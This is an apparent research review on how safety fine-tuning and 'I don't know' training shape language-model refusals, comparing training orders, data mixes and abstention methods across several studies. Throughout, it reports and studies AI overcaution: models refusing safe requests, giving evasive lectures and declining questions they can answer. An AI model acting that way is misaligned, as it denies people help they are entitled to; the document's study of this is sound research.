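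Son and colleagues' scores for the models before training are hard to believe, though. They report that the original Gemma refused more of XSTest's safe prompts (82.8%) than of its unsafe ones (78%). Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, tested the same version of Gemma and found that it refused 16% of the safe prompts. They found that the original Llama refused 4.8% of the safe prompts, compared with 26.4% in Son and colleagues' tests. They also found that Llama gave harmful answers to 1.2% of AdvBench prompts, while Son and colleagues found that it refused 21%. A reply can be harmless without being a refusal, so the two AdvBench figures measure different things, but that hardly explains a gap this large.

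The scoring rules don't clear this up. Son and colleagues published instructions for judging AdvBench and XSTest replies by whether they give practical harmful help, not by whether they are refusals, and "I don't know" counts as harmless. Nearly every reply to a safe prompt would pass as harmless under that rule, so the safe-prompt figures must come from some other rule. Also, six of the 18 safe-prompt figures, all for Qwen and Gemma, don't correspond to a whole number of prompts out of 250 (35.25%, for example, would be 88.1 prompts). Averaging or dropped replies could account for this, but Son and colleagues mention neither.

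The changes are more trustworthy than the absolute levels, and Llama's changes are more trustworthy than Gemma's. If Gemma really started near 16%, reaching 68.6% after "I don't know" training would be a steep rise, and all three models would have changed in the same direction.

"I don't know" training also cut GSM8K accuracy from 65.5% to 42.3% for Llama and from 62.6% to 37.5% for Qwen. Son and colleagues wrote a judge prompt for spotting refusals on GSM8K but report only accuracy, so it's unclear whether the trained models answered wrongly or declined to answer. Declining would be further evidence that the reluctance had spread well beyond trivia. The MMLU scores are of little help here. Zhu and colleagues' recipe for multiple-choice questions trains on MMLU's test questions, and if Son and colleagues followed it, the small MMLU gains of Llama and Qwen could come from having trained on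 those questions.

### Which training came last

The order of the two trainings greatly affected how often the models refused safe requests. Models trained on safety first and knowledge second refused 74.8% (Llama), 65.8% (Qwen) and 84.2% (Gemma) of XSTest's safe prompts. With knowledge first and safety second, they refused 15.2%, 18.2% and 32.4%. Son and colleagues recommend putting knowledge first, which also preserved more of the models' general ability and more of their correct trivia answers.

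The results reported for each order come from a single run. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated some of their own training with three random seeds, and harmful compliance had a standard deviation of 0.5 to 2.5 points. They trained low-rank adapters (small trainable additions to frozen weights), and results from full fine-tuning may vary more. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain gaps of 48 to 60 points in the same direction in three models.

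Son and colleagues suggest that safety training, when it comes first, makes a model less willing to answer in general before the "I don't know" training can make it selective. Results from their models given only safety training offer mixed support for the first part of this explanation. These models answered fewer trivia questions than the original models, but they also refused fewer safe prompts. So safety training alone did not make Llama and Qwen less willing to answer safe prompts, the test where training order mattered most.

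A simpler idea is that the last stage dominates, so each copy should resemble the one trained only on that stage. On safe prompts, this holds fairly well for Llama and Qwen but not for Gemma. Llama and Qwen were at 15.2% and 18.2% after ending on safety, against 12.4% and 20.4% for safety alone. After ending on knowledge, they were at 74.8% and 65.8%, roughly similar to but clearly higher than the 59.6% and 54.8% for knowledge alone. Gemma was at 32.4% after ending on safety, against 79.6% for safety alone.

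The rule fails badly on harmful prompts. Llama refused 31% of AdvBench prompts after knowledge training alone and 95% when safety training came first. For Qwen the figures were 24% and 95%. Knowledge training did not erase the effect of the earlier safety training. The effects of the two accumulated, both on harmful requests and on Natural Questions, where models given safety training and then knowledge training declined 74% to 82% of the questions, about 20 points more than models given only knowledge training.

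The same "I don't know" training had a stronger effect on a model that had already been through safety training. It raised Llama's refusal of safe prompts by 33 points when applied to the original model and by 62 points when applied to the safety-only copy. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also found that the effect of training depended on what came before it, though they used quite different material. They trained Llama on code, German summaries and science questions in all six possible orders and tracked how often it complied with harmful requests. Training on the science questions raised compliance by 5 points when it came first, and by 13 and 22 points in the two orders where it came last.

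A plausible explanation for Son and colleagues' result is that both stages make the model more likely to decline, and the last stage largely determines whether it also declines safe requests. FalseReject contains many prompts that sound alarming but are harmless, paired with helpful answers. Training on it last can therefore correct the over-refusal that "I don't know" training causes, but if it comes first, the later "I don't know" training can undo its effect.

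If this is right, training should end with contrast examples, and putting safety training last is good advice only when the safety data include many of them. A dataset of harmful prompts and refusals might have the opposite effect if used last. Son and colleagues used a single dataset for each aim, so we can't separate the effect of order from the effect of the particular data they used. The choice of data does matter. In *Refuse without Refusal*, models trained on replies that give only a reason had fewer false refusals than models trained on stock refusals, and this held as the safety set grew from 256 to 2,048 examples.

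None of these accounts explains why the copies that ended on safety training often did better than either of the copies with a single training. Llama's GSM8K accuracy fell to 42.3% after knowledge training alone and to 50.3% after safety training alone, but knowledge training followed by safety training left it at 66.6%, slightly above the original. Gemma correctly answered 53.3% of TriviaQA after knowledge training and 45.5% after safety training, but 67.5% after both in that order. Two trainings that each do damage don't usually cancel out, and Son and colleagues offer no explanation. They also picked this order as the best using the same tests they report, which tends to favour whichever version got lucky. Repeating the experiment with new seeds and new test questions would be more useful than analysing these results further.

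Other work offers little evidence that later training generally wipes out earlier training. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) ran pairs of preference trainings in both orders on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They scored each objective by the share of held-out answer pairs on which training had moved the model towards the better answer, so 50% means no change from the original. On one dataset, harmlessness training reached 67.0%, and later helpfulness training lowered it to 61.4%. In the reverse order, helpfulness fell from 66.1% to 55.4%. On a second dataset with a much stronger harmlessness signal, harmlessness stayed at about 96% after helpfulness training. Honesty and instruction-following helped each other in either order.

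These scores come from the probabilities a model assigns to fixed answers, and none of the objectives specifically trained models to say "I don't know". But the scores do show that the outcome depends on how compatible the two aims are and how strong each signal is. Bhandari and colleagues also checked whether the second stage's updates directly opposed the first's. The two were almost at right angles, so the losses looked more like drift than reversal.

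The evidence is stronger for a narrower worry, that ordinary task training can weaken safety when it follows safety training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado report that *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) found a model lost more safety in this order than in the reverse. In their own experiments, all 12 task-only sequences, six on Llama and six on a Mistral model, left the model complying with more harmful requests than it did originally. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) concludes that developers should measure forgetting over the whole post-training pipeline instead of one step at a time. So if a developer follows Son and colleagues' order and then adds a round of coding data, the good results measured after the second stage may not hold after the third.

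### Mixing the two datasets

The mixed copy handled requests about as well as the copy given knowledge training first and safety training second. (Son and colleagues call the mixed copy "merged", but they merged only the data, not the weights of separate models.) It refused 16.0%, 22.4% and 35.8% of the safe prompts, within 5 points of the sequential copy in every model. Its refusal rate on AdvBench was close to the sequential copy's for Llama and Qwen and 8 points lower for Gemma.

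The mixed copies were clearly worse than the sequential copies on factual questions. They answered 37.9% of TriviaQA correctly for Llama, 40.3% for Qwen and 42.7% for Gemma, compared with 57.5%, 44.8% and 67.5% for the sequential copies. They also gave more wrong answers for all three models, so excess caution can't fully explain the gap. When the mixed copies answered a TriviaQA question, they were right 68% to 73% of the time, compared with 79% to 88% for the sequential copies. The mixed copies also scored 6 to 7 points lower on MMLU.

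This is decent evidence that the mixture Son and colleagues used was poor, and weaker evidence against mixing in general. The proportions came from the sizes of the two datasets, which the paper doesn't give, and nobody tuned them. If the knowledge data kept CRaFT's ratio of four "I don't know" replies to one answer, the mixed copy was still training on those replies at the end, when the sequential copy was training on FalseReject's helpful ones instead. A mixture with more answered trivia questions might have closed much of the gap. The sequential copy also had two learning-rate schedules and the mixed copy one, which could affect how much each forgot.

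Developers can also compromise by training in stages and replaying a few earlier examples in each new stage. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested this by adding 500 safety examples to every 5,000 task examples. The safety examples were 350 harmful prompts with refusals and 150 harmless prompts with helpful replies. Averaged over three task orders, Llama complied with 38.3% of harmful requests without replay and 1.2% with it. But the replayed examples also raised its refusal rate on XSTest's safe prompts from 4.8% in the original model to 24.9%.

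They then used the same 500 prompts to train the model to keep the scores that the original model gave to each possible next token, instead of training it on the written replies. The trained model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests and refused 4.5% of safe prompts, both close to the original model's rates. This method preserves bad behaviour as well as good. A Mistral model that had complied with 52% of harmful requests before any of this training still complied with 47% afterwards. Preserving behaviour is the aim when adding a second kind of declining to a model that already handles the first well, but Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not test factual questions that a model should decline.

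Two other options are less common in practice. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed post-training data into pretraining and found that models retained what they learned from it better through later fine-tuning, in all four pipelines it examined. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2025) compares mixing data for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness with training a separate model for each and merging their weights. Merging would avoid the question of order, but the merged model would still need testing on safe requests and answerable questions, like any other model.

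## Adding harmlessness training: the effect on factual questions

After safety training alone, the share of TriviaQA questions that models declined to answer rose by 15 to 30 percentage points in the three models Son and colleagues tested. Few other experiments test harmlessness training alone on plain trivia. Most of the evidence concerns questions on sensitive topics, such as how many Libyans accept homosexuality, and a model that won't answer those may simply have learned to avoid the topic. That can't explain why a model won't name the author of *Pride and Prejudice*.

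### Evasive answers in early assistants

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), an Anthropic paper, describes an early case of evasive answers. The models gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed the slightest displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.

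The data collection method encouraged this. Crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful of two, so the data showed what to avoid but not much about what a good reply would be. "I can't answer that" was nearly always safe, and a model only had to recognise a harmful request to use it, which is easier than learning to be helpful. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem. *Constitutional AI* (2022), which Anthropic published eight months later, replaced crowdworkers' judgements of harmlessness with an AI's and produced models that were "virtually never evasive".

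For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's researchers measured how false refusals change with the amount of safety data. They trained six versions of a model on the same roughly 900,000 helpfulness examples, adding between none and all of about 100,000 safety examples. As the safety data increased, false refusals of ordinary prompts rose from 0.006% to 0.05%, or from one to eight in roughly 16,000 prompts. On 210 borderline prompts, which are harmless but contain alarming words, the rate rose from 15% to 27%. One is a request for a recipe for Christmas crack, a sweet that the model treated as an illegal drug.

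The ordinary prompts included factual questions, such as how Anne Frank's diary was discovered. Meta's result therefore suggests that safety data does little harm to factual answers when helpfulness data outnumbers it nine to one. But Meta counted only refusals that raised irrelevant safety concerns, and excluded replies about the limits of the model's ability, such as one saying that 2024 was beyond its knowledge cutoff. The count therefore doesn't show whether the safety data made the model say "I don't know" more often.

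Some replies are hard to classify as either safety refusals or knowledge abstentions. Meta's researchers asked each version of the model what "sex in a pan", a dessert, tastes like. The version trained without safety data confidently described a spicy Thai dish of fish or meat. The version trained with half the data called the question offensive, and the one trained with all of it replied that it was just a language model without taste buds, then warned against sexual activity with pans. The safety data replaced a wrong answer with a refusal, part of which sounded like knowledge abstention.

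Meta also had the model write replies under a safety instruction, then trained it on those replies with the instruction removed. One such instruction was that, when in doubt, the model should point out what was problematic about a question instead of saying "I don't know". Training on those replies could lead the model to refuse on safety grounds where it would otherwise have said it didn't know. It could also remove facts from the model's answers. When a user asked whether the Republican Party's elephant meant that its members were fat and lazy, the ordinary reply traced the symbol to a cartoon by Thomas Nast. The reply produced with this technique was a lecture on stereotypes that didn't mention the cartoon.

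Refusals can also look like ignorance on a general-knowledge test if the scoring counts only right answers. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that a small Llama 2 chat model refused every "moral scenario" question in MMLU, a set of exam questions.

Developers have since changed their training data. Meta added borderline examples to teach its Llama 3 models to tell safe requests from unsafe ones (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). It also found that 8-billion-parameter models needed a larger share of safety data than 70-billion-parameter models to reach similar safety, which may leave small models more exposed to side effects. Adding safety data reduces compliance with safe requests more when the refusals are stock phrases. In *Refuse without Refusal*, compliance with XSTest's safe prompts fell from 48% after training on 256 such examples to 16% after 2,048. When the examples gave only a reason,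 compliance barely changed between 256 and 1,024 examples.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give "safe completions" instead of choosing between full help and outright refusal. A safe completion can answer a question on biology or cybersecurity at a general level while leaving out dangerous detail. Early chatbots refused to explain how to kill a Linux process, but Lambert cautions that their system prompts (standing instructions from the developer) contributed to such replies, so the training method was not the only cause.

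### Survey questions on sensitive topics

Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, studied sensitive questions on a much larger scale. They asked 26 models 864 questions from two opinion surveys and compared the answers with those of people in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They classed 47 questions as benign (such as how important family is), 788 as moderate, and 29 as sensitive because they covered topics that safety training often targets, including homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance.

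The researchers worded each question in three ways. In the neutral version, they asked only the question. In the persona version, they told the model to imagine being, for example, Jordanian, and in the observer version, they asked how an average Jordanian would respond. They used English and the country's own language.

Across all 16 countries, instruction-tuned models refused 23.9% of sensitive questions and 12.4% of benign ones, a difference of 11.5 percentage points. The difference ranged from −2.9 points for GPT-5 to 37.6 points for ALLaM-7B, a model specialised in Arabic. Among the 17 post-trained models of known size, the difference had no clear relation to the number of parameters.

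The judge that counted refusals, a small model, often flagged replies that contained an answer. Three people checked 500 of the replies it had flagged as refusals, and by majority vote 136 of them (27%) gave a real answer, typically a disclaimer followed by a number. Correcting for this lowered the average excess across all 26 models from 7.3 to 6.2 points, and the excess for one model, FANAR-1.9B, from 20.5 to 1.9. The general pattern remains after the correction, but the figure for any single model could be very inaccurate.

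For OLMo-32B, an open model with a public checkpoint after each training stage, the researchers could follow refusals through post-training. They scored each answer as

accuracy = 1 − |model's answer − survey average| ÷ (highest option − lowest option),

so a perfect match scores 1. The table shows results for the persona wording in English.

| OLMo-32B checkpoint | Sensitive questions refused | Accuracy on those it answered |
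|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 20.5% | 0.477 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 9.3% | 0.599 |
| After preference training (DPO) | 18.6% | 0.670 |
| After reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 0.667 |

After supervised fine-tuning, refusals nearly quadrupled while accuracy on the answered questions rose and then held steady. The pretrained model had not had harmlessness training, so that can't explain its 20.5%. The figure probably reflects rambling replies with no usable answer, which are common before a model learns to follow instructions. Zahraei and colleagues note that some early checkpoints have high non-answer rates with no gap between sensitive and benign questions. The final model's rate was 25 points higher on sensitive questions than on benign ones.

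### Whether the knowledge is withheld or lost

Zahraei and colleagues conclude that post-training mostly blocks answers the model could still give, and only partly erases the information behind them. OLMo-32B's steady accuracy alone can't establish this, because a model that had lost its knowledge of exactly the questions it now refuses would also be as accurate as before on the questions it still answers.

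The researchers therefore looked at the probabilities behind each refusal. For each refusal, they took the scores that the model had given to each possible first token, kept only those for valid options, and turned them into probabilities that add up to 1. The expected answer is then

E = Σ k · pₖ,

where pₖ is the probability of option k. Suppose the options run from 1 to 4 and have probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. The expected answer is 2.9, and if the survey average is 3.0, it scores 0.97 for accuracy.

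On the 29 sensitive questions, these unexpressed answers had an average accuracy of 0.718, compared with 0.690 for the answers that models gave openly. The unexpressed answers were more accurate in 19 of the 23 models with any post-training. The method also passed a basic check. When a model did answer, the option with the highest probability at the first token matched its actual answer 92.5% of the time. This check doesn't directly test the method on refusals, though, since a refusal has no actual answer to compare.

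A difference of 0.028 is less than a tenth of a point on a four-point scale. When the researchers compared refused and answered replies to the same question, the average difference was 0.025 (p = 0.025). On benign questions, it was 0.012 in the same direction, but not statistically significant. Three AI judges picked out a wider set of 222 sensitive questions. On that set, the difference in average accuracy disappeared, although a comparison of the full distribution of answers still slightly favoured the unexpressed ones. Zahraei and colleagues think the effect is limited to the narrow topics that safety training targets. The original set had only 29 questions, so the effect could also depend a good deal on which ones they happened to choose.

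The measurement is also noisy. In the one model Zahraei and colleagues tested, reversing the labels on the answer options shifted a question's accuracy by 0.147 on average, and replacing numbers with letters shifted it by 0.099. They accept that the figure for any single question means little and rely only on averages.

Answers based on knowledge of a country should also change with the country named in the prompt, but the unexpressed answers fitted the named country only slightly better than other countries. Some questions need hardly any local knowledge. For example, Egyptians rated the justifiability of terrorism at 1.1 on a scale from 1 to 10, and a model could get that right by assuming that almost nobody anywhere approves of it. The researchers say that questions on homosexuality were often refused but answered fairly accurately, and that questions on gender equality were answered badly,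 yet the average accuracy is 0.58 for both topics.

Changing a model's internal activity gave more direct evidence. In Llama-3.1-8B, weakening a signal linked to refusal cut refusals to zero, and strengthening it raised them to 100%. But this test used only 20 questions at each setting, and the unaltered model refused just three of them, so weakening the signal could remove only three refusals. In a Tulu 3 model, the researchers copied internal activity from a prompt about a country for which the model answered into a prompt about a country for which it refused. The model then answered in 42 of 48 cases. Those cases came from only eight questions, and the answers may describe the country whose activity was copied rather than the one in the prompt.

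A simpler comparison is more persuasive evidence that models can answer at least some of the questions they refuse. When told to imagine being Jordanian (the persona wording), one OLMo-7B checkpoint refused to rate the claim that university matters more for a boy than for a girl. When asked how an average Jordanian would respond (the observer wording), it answered 3, which matches the survey average. Across all 26 models, refusals of sensitive questions in English fell from 24.1% with the persona wording to 17.6% with the observer wording. It is much less certain that the answers models withhold are better than the ones they give.

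The observer wording may also help for reasons unrelated to refusal. GPT-5 had one of the largest accuracy gains, even though it refused sensitive questions slightly less often than benign ones.

### Attitudes, facts and mixed training data

Only the observer wording is clearly a factual question, about what people in a country told a survey. The neutral wording is a question about the model's own opinion, and a model that replies that it has none is arguably right. The persona wording is an instruction to role-play. The 17.6% figure is therefore the closest of these to a refusal rate on factual questions, and the headline 23.9% does not measure the share of facts that models withhold.

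*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) gave several models a European values survey and dropped eight questions because not every model would answer them. Most of the eight concerned controversial topics or specific institutions. Four were also among the questions that human respondents skipped most often, so safety training may not be the only reason that models decline them.

The topics still suggest that safety training is one cause of the refusals. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026) found that most of the World Values Survey questions that models refused to answer were about subjects such as homosexuality, domestic violence, prostitution and abortion. Fine-tuning the models on real survey answers removed most or all of their refusals. This is consistent with refusal being a learned behaviour that further training can undo, but because the training also supplied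 answers, the result can't show that the models knew them beforehand.

These results don't isolate the effect of harmlessness training, because OLMo's post-training also covers many other skills and its safety data include CoCoNot's mixed examples. The largest rise in OLMo-32B's refusals, from 18.6% to 35.7%, came during reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check, which is not where one would expect harmlessness examples to have their effect. Zahraei and colleagues have good evidence that post-training raised refusals on sensitive topics, but much weaker evidence about which part of it did so.

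GPT-5's result shows that a model can have extensive safety training without this excess of refusals. GPT-5 was also the only one of the 26 models to combine high accuracy on sensitive questions with a low refusal rate. OpenAI's switch to safe completions is a plausible reason, but GPT-5 differs from the other models in many ways, and nobody has tested this by training the same model with and without the change.

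### Plain trivia

Nearly all released chat models have had harmlessness training, and they rarely treat trivia as dangerous. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), researchers gave four released models 14,000 TriviaQA prompts each and searched the replies for refusal phrases. The counts ranged from 3 refusals for GPT-4o to 45, or about 0.3%, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama. The phrases included "I cannot" and "as an AI" but not "I don't know", so the search, like Meta's measure, would miss many cases where a model declined because it didn't know the answer.

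The same counts changed after training that had nothing to do with harm. When the researchers fine-tuned the models to sound warmer, refusals on TriviaQA rose from 14 to 147 for Mistral-small and from 18 to 80 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama. But warmth training cut that Llama's refusals on medical exam questions from 633 to 50. These changes are another reason to train a control copy on ordinary data.

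Son and colleagues found far larger rises than any of these. One likely reason is their judge's broader definition of a refusal. Another is that they fine-tuned finished chat models on a narrow dataset, while Meta mixed its safety data with far more helpfulness data. Their experiment shows that safety fine-tuning can make a small model decline more trivia questions, but a developer's full training may not have the same effect.

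Anthropic's early paper *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* found that, across six benchmarks including TriviaQA, training for helpfulness and harmlessness together tended to raise the scores of large models and lower those of small ones. That is mildly reassuring for large models, but the scores don't show whether a model answered wrongly or declined to answer, or how much of the change came from harmlessness data rather than helpfulness data.

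SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, would help because it counts correct, incorrect and unattempted answers separately. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) adds a second pass to tests of this kind. The first prompt allows the model to return "UNANSWERED", and the second forces it to answer the questions it declined.

This procedure would work well for testing the effect of harmlessness training. An experimenter could run both passes on a model before and after the training and look at the questions that only the trained copy declined. If its forced answers to those questions are mostly right, the training made it reluctant to give answers it still knows. If the original answered them correctly and the trained copy gets them wrong, the training probably damaged its knowledge. Both copies would need the same prompts, since the study's prompts range from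 allowing "UNANSWERED" when the model is unsure to telling it to prefer "UNANSWERED" over any risk of a wrong answer.

### What figures for released models can show

Developers now publish results for new models on both refusing requests and abstaining from factual questions, though their summaries often give no numbers. According to Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), the model rarely refuses benign requests on sensitive subjects. When answering factual questions from memory, it abstains less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gives more correct and more incorrect answers. It also gives undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models do.

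These changes look like a general shift towards answering. The change from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 seems to go the other way. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably in cybersecurity-related coding tests, but also refused more legitimate ones, and that it hallucinated less overall. But harmlessness training is only one of many differences between released models, so neither these two pairs nor a correlation across many models can isolate its effect.

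Published figures can show which combinations of behaviors are possible. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, had a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. So a developer can't defend a high over-refusal rate as an unavoidable result of making a model safe. To show the same for trivia, a developer would need to report the share of questions the model didn't attempt, along with the same version's refusal rates for harmful and benign requests.

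Some refusals don't come from the model's training. Claude Fable 5 had separate classifiers that detected risky requests and passed them to a weaker model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on about 8% of the tasks in one independent set of benchmarks, mostly on science questions. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that by August, Anthropic had cut its biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives. Someone testing Fable 5 from outside before and after that change could easily have mistaken its effects for a change in the model.

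OpenAI's models raise similar difficulties. OpenAI says that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models, and that users with legitimate requests can retry them on a less capable model. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to be more cautious with users flagged as high risk, so it may answer the same question differently depending on who asks.

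Developers can avoid most of these problems. In version 5.2, as before, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A difference between the two on a factual test would therefore come from the safeguards. Anthropic also lets outside evaluators test versions of its models with and without harmlessness training. Asking both versions the same trivia questions, with the classifiers off, would measure spillover far more directly than comparing released models.

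## Adding "I don't know" training: the effect on answerable questions and safe requests

Researchers have often measured how many answerable questions a model stops answering after "I don't know" training. They have checked much less often whether the model also refuses more safe requests that don't ask for facts, such as a request to draft a meal plan.

### How many answerable questions a model gives up

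Yang and colleagues trained LLaMA2-Chat-13B on 8,000 TriviaQA questions. They asked the model each question ten times and used its replies to create several versions of the training answers. In ABSOLUTE, the model learns to answer a question if at least one of its ten attempts was right, and otherwise to apologise and decline. CONFIDENCE-VERB follows the same rule but puts a phrase such as "I'm fairly confident that" before each answer, and CONFIDENCE-NUM uses a percentage instead. MULTISAMPLE turns every attempt into a separate training example and replaces each wrong answer with "I don't know", so a question the model got right seven times out of ten appears with seven answers and three abstentions.

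The table gives the results in percent. The easy questions are 1,000 that the model wrote itself and had already answered correctly.

| Version | Prudence, TriviaQA | Over-conservativeness, TriviaQA | Over-conservativeness, Natural Questions subset | Over-conservativeness, easy questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, no training | 33.8 | 12.5 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| ABSOLUTE | 47.7 | 9.9 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
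| CONFIDENCE-NUM | 61.1 | 12.4 | 12.2 | 5.1 |
| CONFIDENCE-VERB | 58.9 | 10.7 | 13.6 | 3.6 |
| MULTISAMPLE | 67.7 | 15.9 | 24.4 | 9.4 |

The trained copies declined 10% to 16% of the TriviaQA questions that the original model had answered correctly. MULTISAMPLE was the best at declining questions the model would get wrong, but it declined nearly a quarter of the answerable questions in Natural Questions.

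The prompt caused part of this effect. The trained copies received a prompt saying that it was fine to decline, while the untrained model received only the question. When the untrained model was given that prompt too, it declined 12.5% of the TriviaQA questions it could answer, a larger share than ABSOLUTE or CONFIDENCE-VERB declined after training. On the other two sets, training reduced the number of answers more than the prompt did.

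Over-conservativeness was lower in larger models. With CONFIDENCE-VERB, it was 11.4% on TriviaQA for the 7-billion-parameter model and 6.5% for the 70-billion-parameter one. Developers can also choose how many correct attempts to require before teaching the model to answer a question. When Yang and colleagues required more than one in ten, both prudence and over-conservativeness rose.

Adding a small amount of training data in a new format can change the result substantially. The trained copies rarely declined multiple-choice questions from MMLU, so the researchers added 284 MMLU questions to the 8,000 from TriviaQA. MULTISAMPLE's over-conservativeness on MMLU rose from 4% to 45%, and its accuracy fell from 50% to 34%. CONFIDENCE-VERB's over-conservativeness rose only from 1% to 5%. One likely reason is that MULTISAMPLE makes ten examples from each question, and the original model got about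 half of MMLU wrong, so many of the new examples would have taught the model to decline.

### Two kinds of conflicting labels

Zhu and colleagues trace over-abstention to two faults in training data that researchers sort by whether the model answered correctly, as R-Tuning does.

They call one fault *static conflict*. Suppose a model knows the capital of Australia but gets the capital of Kazakhstan wrong. The model represents the two questions very similarly, but training teaches it to answer one and say "I don't know" to the other. A model that can't tell such questions apart will tend to treat them alike. This conflict could just as easily make a model answer too often, but Zhu and colleagues' data has four "I don't know" examples for every answered one, which probably makes the model more likely to decline.

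The other fault, *dynamic conflict*, develops during training. Suppose the model correctly names the author of *Middlemarch* in only three of ten attempts, so the question gets an "I don't know" label. Fine-tuning often helps a model use knowledge it already has, so after practice on other questions it might succeed seven times in ten. The label doesn't change, so each further pass over the data trains the model to withhold an answer it can now give.

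To find these questions, the researchers rehearsed a copy of the model by fine-tuning it on the questions it already answered most correctly and consistently, then retested it on all the questions. On MMLU, the probability of the correct option rose for 69% of the questions where it had started below 0.5. That figure overstates the problem, because it counts rises of any size, and random drift alone would produce a rise about half the time. On TriviaQA, 12% of initially unknown questions improved after rehearsal on 200 questions, and 23% improved after rehearsal on 8,000.

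Their remedy, CRaFT, filters the data in two steps:

1. Among the questions the model usually gets wrong, it discards those that improved in the rehearsal.
2. It ranks the remaining questions by certainty, which for open-ended questions means how similar the model's ten replies are to one another. It keeps the most certain of the known questions as examples to answer and the least certain of the unknown ones as examples to decline.

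The second step removes many of the borderline questions where near-identical examples get opposite labels. The researchers then train the original model, not the rehearsal copy, on the remaining questions.

Anyone copying the method should check which questions it discards, because the published algorithm and a diagram of the method differ. The diagram discards only questions whose score improved, while the algorithm also discards those whose score stayed the same. Under the algorithm's rule, a question that the model got wrong in all ten attempts could never become an "I don't know" example, because its score cannot fall.

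The results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in percent, compare CRaFT with plain sorting by correctness.

| Test | Version | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Right when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Original | 66.8 | 33.1 | 0 | 67 |
| | Plain sorting | 63.9 | 21.6 | 14.5 | 75 |
| | CRaFT | 53.3 | 9.6 | 37.1 | 85 |
| TriviaQA | Original | 66.8 | 33.2 | 0 | 67 |
| | Plain sorting | 45.4 | 13.2 | 41.4 | 77 |
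| | CRaFT | 43.5 | 10.9 | 45.6 | 80 |
| Natural Questions | Original | 40.3 | 59.7 | 0 | 40 |
| | Plain sorting | 17.2 | 25.6 | 57.2 | 40 |
| | CRaFT | 19.0 | 27.5 | 53.5 | 41 |

Zhu and colleagues present CRaFT as a cure for over-abstention, but on MMLU and TriviaQA it declined more questions than plain sorting did and gave fewer correct answers. What improved was the exchange of lost answers for avoided errors. They measure this with a "truthful helpfulness score", which simplifies to

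score = C₁ − W₁ × (C₀ ÷ W₀),

where C and W are the correct and wrong shares, and 0 and 1 mark the original and the trained model. A model that declines at random scores 0. If the original gave two correct answers for every wrong one, as Llama did on MMLU, then avoiding one error is worth giving up two correct answers. A developer who values correct answers more highly could reasonably prefer plain sorting.

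CRaFT raised the score from 20.4 to 34.0 on MMLU and from 18.8 to 21.5 on TriviaQA. On Natural Questions, which the training data did not include, it scored only 0.4. The original model would have scored about the same by declining to answer a random half of those questions.

### When the model also has documents to read

Many assistants search for documents and read them before answering. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how "I don't know" training works in that setting in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* They first identified the questions Qwen-2.5-7B could answer from memory, then tested several trained versions without documents, with ten irrelevant documents, and with one relevant document among nine irrelevant ones. The table shows the percentage of known questions that each version declined.

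| Training | No documents | Ten irrelevant | One relevant, nine irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 35.5 | 0 |
| R-Tuning | 10.5 | 67.8 | 6.6 |
| With irrelevant documents | 3.9 | 27.0 | 17.1 |
| With relevant documents | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With both kinds | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |

Irrelevant documents made even the untrained model decline a third of the questions it knew, and R-Tuning nearly doubled that share. Zhou and colleagues suggest that R-Tuning teaches a model to decline when it feels unsure, without teaching it to ignore documents that make it unsure for no good reason. (This is their reading of the scores, not something they observed inside the model.)

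Training with irrelevant documents in the prompt worked better. The model learned to answer if it knew the answer and to decline if it didn't. But it had seen only unhelpful documents in training, and it declined 17% of the questions it knew the answer to when a relevant document was available.

The zeros in the last two rows are less impressive because those two versions rarely declined even when they should have. The version trained only with relevant documents never declined anything. When all ten documents were irrelevant, the version trained with both kinds declined just 9% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 54% for the version trained with irrelevant documents.

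Zhou and colleagues also tried a check at the time of answering. They compared the model's uncertainty with and without the documents to judge whether it already knew the answer, and considered having it decline only if it seemed not to know. With ten irrelevant documents, this check cut over-abstention in the version trained on irrelevant documents to 18%, compared with 46% with a single uncertainty threshold. The check requires generating several extra replies per question and tuning thresholds on separate data.

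### Rewards for abstaining

Reinforcement learning lets a developer set the price of abstaining directly. If a correct answer earns c, an abstention a and a wrong answer w, a model with probability p of being right earns more on average by answering when

p > (a − w) ÷ (c − w).

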